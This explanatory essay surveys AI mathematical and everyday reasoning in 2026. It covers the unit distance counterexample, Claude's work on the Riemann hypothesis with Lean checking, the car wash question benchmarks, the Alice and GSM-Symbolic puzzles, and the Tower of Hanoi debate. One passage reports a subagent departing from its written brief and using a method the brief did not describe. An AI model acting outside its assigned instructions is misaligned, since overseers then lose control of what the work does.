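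By page 95 the summary contains a complete argument, and much of the rest is checking. The model checked at least six times that no two points end up in the same place. Near the end, it rebuilt the number systems differently to avoid some technical complications. The nine mathematicians later returned to the original construction because they found it slightly simpler to write down.

### Why larger number systems give more pairs

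As complex numbers, the points of Erdős's grid are the Gaussian integers a + bi scaled down by a common factor, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In the Gaussian integers, 5 is not prime, since 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing 2 + i by 2 − i gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies at distance one from zero. On the grid with spacing 1/5, it is the partner three steps across and four steps up.

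Every prime of the right kind splits into a pair of factors like this. With t primes, there are 2^t ways to choose one factor from each pair, and each choice gives a different direction in which a point can have a partner. More directions from the Gaussian integers therefore require more primes, which keep getting larger.

The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. A number field extends the ordinary fractions by solutions of polynomial equations, and its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its elements. The Gaussian integers belong to a field of degree 2. In a suitable field of degree 2f, each of the t primes splits into f pairs of factors, which gives 2^(tf) choices, a number that grows exponentially with f.

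Only some of these choices are usable, because the factors are ideals, which multiply like numbers but need not correspond to actual numbers in the field. Ideals fall into classes, and dividing one choice by another gives a number only if both are in the same class. The fields in the proof have at most H^f classes, where H is a constant, so some class contains at least 2^(tf)/H^f choices. This equals e^(γf), with γ = t ln 2 − ln H, so the model needed enough primes to make γ positive without making H too large.

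The numbers in such a field crowd together when all plotted in one plane, so the model placed them in a space with f complex coordinates, where they form a regular lattice. It took the lattice points inside a bounded region and discarded all but one coordinate of each, which left points in an ordinary plane. Each chosen direction has length one in every coordinate, so two points that differ by one of these directions in the larger space are still one unit apart in the plane.

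The region contains at most e^(Bf) points, for another constant B. Even after allowing for partners outside the region, the arrangement has at least ½ n e^(γf/2) pairs. Since f is at least (ln n)/B, this is at least ½ n^(1 + γ/(2B)). Neither γ nor B changes as the field grows, so the gain in the exponent does not shrink to zero, which disproves the conjecture.

The argument still needs an infinite sequence of suitable fields. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich and later work by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna already provided the tools for this. Alon and colleagues identify letting the degree of the field go to infinity as a new ingredient.

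The original proof gave no value for the gain in the exponent. The companion paper's simplified version gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. At that rate, n would need more than 10³⁶ digits before the extra factor reached two. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened every step and raised the exponent to 1.014114. The extra factor then reaches two when n has 22 digits, ignoring a constant. A blog post, *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), adjusts Sawin's argument to reach about 1.0317. Its author called the claim tentative, then added that the proof had held up under independent verification. The best known upper bound on the exponent is still 4/3, so the true growth rate remains open.

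The construction's advantage over a square grid appears only for huge numbers of points. Understanding AI drew a small arrangement built in a similar way, with 1,345 points and 5,916 pairs one unit apart. That is fewer pairs than a square grid produces with only 1,296 points, which is 7,632.

### Why people had missed it

Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, explains in the companion paper why the obvious generalisation looks hopeless. The idea is to replace the Gaussian integers with one larger field and take more and more points from it. This gives exactly Erdős's growth rate for every field, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would help. The gain appears only when the region stays the same size and the field grows. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample with varying fields, but he kept their degree bounded. He had thought of increasing the degree, which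 he calls "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, says that to reach this result a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a statement that Erdős believed, persist with other number fields, and know enough of the relevant theory to recognise that the fields exist. He credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. His surprise lessened when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and again when he saw that it generalised Erdős's construction.

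Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do, and was relieved to learn that the model had instead found a counterexample. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, but he could imagine a model finding a counterexample by trying many things. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. The first hint for this proof would be to look for a counterexample, which had never occurred to him, and he guesses that the full list of hints would be fairly short. He would still have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

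Two later experiments fit Gowers's guess. Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture when given a small hint, as Understanding AI reports. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness that ran many agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the agents had a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. The harness's developers ran this test after the answer was public, so they at least knew that the problem could be solved.

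The mathematicians differ on how far the result was beyond what people could have done. Noga Alon writes that the model did what many excellent researchers had tried and failed to do. Wood believes that the experts who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and asked them to look for one. Both can be right if, as Bloom thinks, most of the earlier effort went into trying to prove the conjecture. Wood's team would also have started with the hint that Gowers considers so valuable. Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, argues that if a wrong belief and narrow specialisation kept people from the answer, they have probably kept mathematicians from other good results too.

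### What people did with the proof

The model's proof was valid but more complicated than necessary. It used many primes and had to balance their number against the number of classes. Sawin noticed that a single prime was enough if the argument used higher powers of its factors. This helped the nine mathematicians fit a complete proof into a few pages. They also supplied the history the model had omitted. Wood points out that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas that were already in print.

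Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues later applied similar techniques to the sum-product conjecture, another of Erdős's problems, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. Bloom, who had already thought about that problem quite a bit, told New Scientist that people try harder once they know something might be possible. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), posted on Terence Tao's blog in July, reworked the argument again.

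Victor Wang, another of the nine, observes that checking went smoothly because the final argument was short, and that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer one. Getting longer arguments checked became a practical problem within six months.

### A failed attempt and a better bound

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis holds that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove it but made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%.

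Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are separate instances of the model with their own instructions. His later messages were mostly encouragement such as "keep going". The two sessions produced 31 million tokens.

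To catch bad arguments, each subagent's written brief required a control case, such as a similar function for which the hypothesis is false, according to Anthropic's account of the session. An argument that would also prove the hypothesis for that function must contain a mistake. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reports that one subagent found that its assigned approach did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way not described in its brief and claimed a bound of one half.

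Two Anthropic mathematicians checked the final result, and Claude worked with another employee to produce a version that a computer could verify. The new bound came from combining existing work by several mathematicians. Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Raising the percentage further would not have proved it, since a single zero off the line would make the hypothesis false.

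### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his letter on who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the right counterpart of that setting. Claude then took the lead and, he writes, "far outpaced me near the finish line". He was astonished when Claude proposed repeating a certain construction about √X times to handle a sum of length X. In August a layman had supplied encouragement, but this time an expert supplied the initial direction, so Claude did not find the proof alone.

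It weakens the comfort Gowers took from the unit distance result. The Riemann hypothesis needed a proof, and no counterexample could have settled it this way. Gowers himself had bet against a plateau. Forecasters were less prepared. A week before the announcement, a public forecast still pointed to 2035.

Alpöge released a four-page note and 17 million lines of code, but no conventional paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The author writes down the theorem and every step of the proof. A small program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and results already proved.

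This kind of checking matters a great deal for long reasoning. If a proof has a million steps and a model gets each one right 99.99% of the time, the chance that it makes no mistake is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. With a checker that rejects faulty steps, the model has about a hundred steps to repair. Mathematicians have started to rely on such checks. When Tristan Buckmaster made results on fluid equations public in September, he held one back because its Lean check had not finished, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

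A proof checker would accept a flawless proof of a subtly different theorem, because it can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. All this took about a day.

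Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a further check of all 175,187 files. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors. A version with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, followed on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

The original length is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning the theorem requires. Claude had written 13 million lines of Lean for Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an argument that specialists already understood. Some of the length comes from spelling out every detail, and some from the way Claude writes. Alpöge expected his proof to become much simpler, and it was at least much shorter within five days.

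The proof took longer to understand than to check. Rubinstein wrote a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, and it had reached 265 pages by 22 November, a day after the Lean community had certified the whole proof. The guide was then the fullest explanation for mathematicians, but it was incomplete. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright.

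## A question most people get right: should I walk or drive to the car wash?

The best-known simple error LLMs made in 2026 takes one step of reasoning to avoid. In February, a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking. But the car has to be at the car wash, so he should drive. The correct answer depends on an implicit constraint, an unstated condition that the goal requires.

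A typical wrong answer is to walk, on the grounds that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. That would be good advice for most short trips.

### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, by Wunderlich, describes a test by Opper, a company that provides access to many LLMs. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models correctly chose to drive. Over ten further tries, only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right at least once, and 33 were never right. Success did not depend only on general ability, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, older model, was right every time, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never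 were.

Some correct answers gave reasons unrelated to getting the car to the car wash. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. It made the same argument on all ten later tries but recommended walking. Claude Opus 4.5 advised the user to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it.

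Opper also had a polling company, Rapidata, give 10,000 people the same choice. Most of them (71.5%) correctly chose to drive, but not everyone did. Tang (2026) claims in *BrainBench* that anyone would correctly answer a similar question, about returning a rental car to an agency across the street, but did not test any people.

Some participants may have tapped a button without reading the question. If everyone who read it answered correctly and the rest chose at random, 57% of participants must have been guessing, which seems too many. Others may have skimmed the question, noticed only the distance, and chosen to walk, a mistake that would look much like the models'. If skimming explained all the wrong answers, only 28.5% of participants would need to have done it.

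Seven of the 53 models did better than the human average of 71.5%. Wunderlich compares GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, to the average person. But GPT-5 gave different answers to the same question, while each person answered only once. The human average could therefore come from a majority who would always choose to drive and a minority who would always choose to walk.

People also disagreed about whether the test was fair. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* reports that some defenders of the models called the question unclear. In the same article, IBM scientist Chris Hay says the failures typically came from small models or from models with their reasoning switched off. Opper's results only partly support this. Grok 4.1 was right eight times with reasoning and never without it, but Kimi K2 Thinking, which also reasons, was right only twice.

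### Changing the distance

Counting answers does not show what they depend on. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore measured how strongly seven models leaned towards each answer. They used models whose parameters anyone can download, which allowed them to read the probabilities directly. After the question they added the word "Final:" to the start of the model's reply, and then compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

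s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

A positive score means the model gives WALK a higher probability than DRIVE. At +2.2, WALK is about nine times as likely as DRIVE, and at +13.8 it is about a million times as likely. The models wrote no reasoning before this point, so the score measures only their immediate preference.

With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and, as a control, asked the models about going to a coffee shop at the same distances. It makes sense to walk to a coffee shop that is near and drive to one that is far, but driving to the car wash is right at every distance.

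If a model treats the car's presence as a requirement, its car-wash score should stay below zero and roughly flat at every distance. If the model treats it as one consideration among others, the car-wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but lie closer to driving. All seven models showed this second pattern, with correlations between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97.

| Model | Car wash at 100 m, average score | Coffee shop at 10 m, score | Average shift from coffee shop to car wash | Correlation of the curves | First tested distance at which the model drives to the car wash |
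|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | +26.7 | −10.1 | 0.97 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | +13.8 | −4.9 | 0.97 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | +17.8 | −7.1 | 0.80 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | +8.4 | −2.9 | 0.96 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | +6.1 | −2.4 | 0.96 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | +4.6 | −2.0 | 0.94 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | +0.9 | −2.5 | 0.92 | 10 m |

The constraint had its largest effect on Qwen3-4B, where it cut the odds of answering "walk" by a factor of about 24,000. The model still got the question wrong because its bias towards walking short distances was so strong. The constraint affected GPT-OSS-120B much less. That model got the question right mainly because it had only a slight bias towards walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to change its answer.

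A person might also feel surer about driving when the car wash is 10 kilometres away, so a curve that falls with distance isn't a mistake in itself. The six models failed because the constraint shifted their scores too little at short distances. When Li and colleagues asked about carrying a heavy purchase home, the shift was larger, and four of the six models chose correctly at every distance. Their curves still followed the control, so even a model that always answers a question correctly may be weighing the constraint against the distance.

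### Removing the constraint

A model that always recommends driving would get the car wash question right without considering the car. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a small edit. In one pair, replacing a couch with a lamp removes the constraint, because a person can carry a lamp. They then compared how often a model chose the more demanding option, such as driving, in each version:

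S = p(demanding option | constraint applies) − p(demanding option | constraint absent)

The researchers call this difference selectivity. It is 1 for a model that always chooses correctly and 0 for a model that always drives. Human raters chose the demanding option in 96.5% of cases with the constraint and 9.8% without it, for a selectivity of 0.867. That figure is optimistic because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters mostly agreed.

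In July 2026 they tested ten models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score when the constraint applied, but it chose the demanding option in 18% of cases without the constraint, which put it fourth. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first with a selectivity of 0.876, slightly above the human figure, while GPT-5.4 reached 0.610 and Llama 4 Scout 0.410. All ten models acted on a constraint that wasn't there more often than they missed one that was, so a test with only car-wash-style questions would have overstated how well they all did.

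The models still had trouble when something had to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash. They chose correctly in 73% of these cases on average, compared with 92–100% for other kinds of constraint, such as a shop that doesn't offer the needed service. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose to drive only 46% of the time.

### Knowing about the constraint without using it

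A model might miss the constraint because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't use it. To look for that knowledge inside two models, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a question contained the constraint. The classifier was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. However, the questions with and without the constraint also differ in wording, so the classifier may have detected the wording rather than the constraint.

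They next ran the models on a question that stated the constraint explicitly and copied some of the resulting internal activity into a run on the original question. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the odds of the correct answer by a factor of about 600 and hardly affected questions without the constraint. In GPT-OSS-20B, it changed almost nothing. The researchers conclude that both models contain the information but GPT-OSS-20B does not use it to decide. The Qwen result is good evidence that the information can guide the answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the evidence for their conclusion comes mainly from the classifier.

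In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem by giving models 1,145 requests directly. None of the requests can succeed; examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon and fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The researchers included numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, rejecting 54.8% of the requests for the right reason. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but still went along with the request in 44.0% of cases. Models that failed could often state the underlying facts when asked about them without the task.

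These percentages do not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues tried each request on a strong model while building the test and rewrote the ones it rejected too easily. The follow-up questions are more informative because they show that many of the failures did not come from missing knowledge.

### Writing down the goal first

A different prompt might get a model to use knowledge it already has. Jo (2026) tested this in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, running each prompt 20 times. Without instructions the model was never right, and asking it to act as an expert adviser didn't help. Adding facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised the success rate to 30%.

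A template called STAR, borrowed from job interview advice, worked much better, raising the success rate to 85%. It requires the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before giving its recommendation. In all 17 correct answers, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, which makes driving the natural conclusion. In the three wrong ones, it described the task as getting the person there. Combining the template with the user's details raised the success rate to 95%, and adding further background information raised it to 100%.

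Jo then tried the template in InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product, and reported the results in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026). With the short prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 20 runs, and in all 100 runs of a repeat test. When the template was one part of InterviewMate's 60-line prompt, the model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. Only two of those six correct answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

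In one run, the model began with "Short answer: Walk." and then worked through the template, correctly noting that the car had to be at the car wash. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. This is plausible, but the long prompt differed from the short one in dozens of lines, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of answering first. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so it's unclear how much of the 100% was due to the template.

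A prompt that fixes the car wash question may simply make a model more inclined to drive. Li and colleagues tested for this with their paired questions, using three prompts on four models. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. Another prompt asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable. With that prompt, DeepSeek R1 chose the demanding option 31 percentage points more often when nothing required it. It did no better on the questions with a real constraint, where it was already right 96% of the time.

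### Twenty kinds of trap

BrainBench extends the idea to 100 questions in 20 categories, with each category built around one kind of trap. In one question, the user needs to get their boat repaired at a dock 100 metres along the shore and asks whether to walk or sail there. In another, the user's internet is down and they ask whether to google a solution or call the provider. Tang tested eight Claude and GPT models. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%.

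The five hardest and five easiest categories had these average scores:

| Category | Trap | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit physical constraint | A short distance hides the need to bring an object | 40.0% |
| Wrong vantage point | The obvious place to look from has no view of the target | 40.0% |
| Semantic scope | A key word such as "exactly" is easy to misread | 50.0% |
| Default assumption | A stereotype fills in an unstated detail | 51.7% |
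| Social intent | A literal answer misses a request or sarcasm | 56.7% |
| Goal and means | An action associated with the goal does not achieve it | 78.3% |
| Temporal impossibility | The time for the action has already passed | 78.3% |
| State tracking | The name of an event distracts from its result | 80.0% |
| Counting | The obvious sum is the wrong one | 81.7% |
| Growth | Exponential growth looks linear | 95.0% |

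The other ten categories fall between 59.2% and 75.8%. Older models lower some category averages. For example, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini got none of the questions about physical constraints right, so the other six models must have averaged about 53% on them. Growth puzzles may be easy because the classic examples, such as lily pads that double in number every day, are common in training text.

Extended thinking raised Claude Opus 4.6's overall score by three percentage points. Its score rose 33 points on social intent and fell 20 on semantic scope, but each category has only five questions. Although Tang describes running each question ten times, the total of 300 answers per model corresponds to three runs. With three runs, a 20-point drop is three answers out of 15, which could easily be chance.

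### Alice's sisters and Oliver's kiwis

Researchers were changing details of simple problems well before the car wash question appeared. In May 2024 a group published a puzzle in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters each brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. If she has four brothers and two sisters, each brother has three sisters.

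*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four versions of a problem that differed only in the numbers. GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another, with 60 attempts at each. This difference does not show in its 48% average. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, while most other models were below 40%.

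The researchers used three control questions to test whether the models lacked a basic skill. The questions described the same family but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original puzzle, M + 1. Models did well on all three controls, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The models could count Alice as a girl and add one, but did not reliably do so in the original puzzle.

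Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the puzzle, and solved it nearly every time. But it did badly on a closely related version that the researchers had not yet published, which involved both Alice and her brother Bob. They suspected that the original had entered its training data. To test whether that could explain the result, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original puzzle. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original, but it still did badly on the one with Alice and Bob. Training on a puzzle can therefore produce the same pattern, though this does not prove that Claude's training data contained the puzzle.

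The reasoning models of early 2025 did better, but their accuracy still varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8% on a version about friends instead of siblings, although it scored 79.8% on a hard mathematics contest. A smaller model trained on its reasoning traces scored 72.6% on the same contest but 0.3% on the friends puzzle.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) made similar changes to grade-school word problems and also added irrelevant remarks. In its best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Across many problems, such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

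Nezhurina and colleagues object that changing the numbers in such word problems does not make strong models break down, since GPT-4o handles the variations well. Adding an irrelevant remark, as the kiwi problem does, is a different test. It is more like the car wash question, because in both the model gives too much weight to a detail in the text. But the car wash question also requires an unstated fact, whereas the kiwi problem contains everything needed for the answer.

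All these scores are now out of date. Both problems have been public for more than two years, so a new model may answer correctly only because it was trained on them.

### From one famous question to the whole class

The car wash question has become less useful for the same reason. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM researcher, says in the company's article that it no longer works as a challenge because it has been on Reddit and "it's been learned."

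A model that answers the question correctly without having seen it may still get similar questions wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time in Opper's test, whose results were published four days after the original post, too soon for any of the models to have learned the answer from the discussion. It was also right on every question with a constraint in the pairs by Li and colleagues, which suggests that its success wasn't just luck. But it got only 80.6% of the questions right in an earlier set by the same group in which something had to be at the destination, and 73% of BrainBench's questions about physical constraints. It scored 27.2% on the missing-prerequisite requests in Wu's deliberately difficult test.

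How the question is asked also matters. When Li and colleagues measured GPT-OSS-120B's immediate preference, it preferred driving in all six phrasings. In Opper's test, where it had to give its reasoning, it was right once in ten tries. It was also right on only 31.7% of the questions in the earlier set that required something to be at the destination.

Newer models do much better on everyday trick questions in general. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about physical situations, social sense and misleading wording. GPT-4o scored 17.8% and o1-preview 41.7%, according to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in late 2025. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) records that by 8 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, both above the human average of 83.7%.

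That human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With so few answers, its margin of error is at least as large as the models' lead of about three points, so the best models now appear to do about as well as these nine people. Claude Fable 5.1 still gets roughly one question in seven wrong. Some of the wrong answers that late-2026 models give in *Humanity's First Exam* would be correct for a more familiar version of the question.

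## Many easy steps in a row: the Tower of Hanoi

Unlike the car wash question, which takes one step of reasoning, the Tower of Hanoi can take hundreds or thousands of easy steps. In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of leading models on this puzzle fell to zero as it got longer, and they suspected a basic limit on how these models reason. Five months later, another group got a small model to make more than a million moves in a row without an error.

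### The puzzle and its solution

The puzzle has three pegs, with n disks stacked on the first in order of size, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The standard solution is recursive, meaning it relies on solving a smaller version of the same puzzle. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the middle peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, and finally the n − 1 smaller disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 and M(1) = 1, so M(n) = 2^n − 1. Three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

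A player can also follow a simpler rule. On every other turn, the player moves the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs. On the turns in between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A player who can see the pegs and knows the direction therefore never has to plan ahead.

### What Apple found

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles because they could make them longer without changing the rules and check every move with a simulator. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, they used three others:

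- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write long reasoning traces. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model trained on R1's traces. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times without tools, and an attempt failed if it contained a single wrong move.

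On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the fall began at seven or eight disks. R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts but almost never solved the nine-disk puzzle.

The reasoning traces grew with the size of the puzzle but, to the researchers' surprise, became shorter again near the point of collapse, although the models were mostly far below their output limits. Accuracy also did not improve when the prompt included the recursive algorithm, which surprised Shojaee and colleagues because they had expected following an algorithm to be much easier than finding one. They concluded that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

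Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, welcomed the paper in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an article in Communications of the ACM, as evidence that even the latest reasoning models fail on problems too far from their training data. An Alignment Forum post, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, accused Apple's researchers of overlooking mundane explanations for the results.

### What the critics got right

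*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is the best-known reply. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. He says he intended the paper as "obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*), but it raised serious objections.

Lawsen first argued that the models had reached their token limit. He estimates ten tokens per move, so a list for twelve disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for thirteen about 82,000. Apple allowed 64,000, so the limit matters only from thirteen disks up, and accuracy had fallen to zero well before that. Apple's researchers have since dropped puzzles with more than twelve disks. In a revised reply, Lawsen argues that models also cut their lists short well before the limit, and he quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures and the shorter traces. But stopping early makes a list incomplete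 and doesn't explain wrong moves. Apple's simulator typically found the first wrong move around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

His second objection was correct. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and Apple had counted them as failures. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat for k people can take N pairs across only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Apple used a boat for three, which can handle five pairs but not six. The revised paper leaves out the larger puzzles. However, most models had already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and Claude made its first mistake as early as move 4. A long list of steps can't be the cause of these failures. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models have seen few such puzzles in training.

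Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" from a few trials, with answers under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models could state the method, although the program is so well known that they may have remembered it. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, similarly attribute the collapse to how Apple set up the test, and call it an "agentic gap". Apple's researchers reply that a mathematics teacher who asks students to solve integrals by hand wants to know what they understand, which software would hide. An agent that has to solve a Tower of Hanoi should write a program, but many long tasks contain steps that no program can easily do, so it still matters how reliably a model carries out steps itself.

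Apple supplied the algorithm for two puzzles, and the result is solid for the Tower of Hanoi but weaker for Checker Jumping. The Checker Jumping algorithm tries possible moves and goes back when they fail, so the model still has to search for the right moves.

Apple's main measurement therefore still shows that reasoning models from early 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred easy moves, even with enough room for the output and the algorithm in the prompt. The reasoning traces did get shorter, but the reason is unclear. The evidence for a barrier to reasoning is much weaker, because a small error rate at each step would produce a very similar collapse in accuracy.

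### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and can't repair a mistake. It then completes n steps without an error with probability p^n. The chance falls to 50% at n = ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 steps for p = 0.999. The Tower of Hanoi needs even higher accuracy as disks are added:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors if each move is 99.9% accurate | Accuracy per move needed for a 50% chance |
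|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 97.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 99.73% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 99.93% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | less than 1 in 10^455 | 99.99993% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves seven disks 90% of the time would solve nine disks 66% of the time, eleven disks 18% of the time, and twelve disks 3% of the time. Plotted against the number of disks, these rates seem to collapse suddenly, although the model is no worse at any single move. R1's results fit this pattern. Squaring its 18.2% success rate for eight disks gives about 3% for nine, and a model with a 3% success rate has more than a 40% chance of failing 25 times in a row.

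Apple's researchers reject the related explanation that the random choice of tokens causes the errors. When they made R1 always pick the most probable token, it failed at eight disks instead of nine. But this result doesn't rule out a steady error rate, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

Still, the errors were not fully independent or equally likely at every step. If they had been, the first mistake would have come at about the same point for any large number of disks. Instead, Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

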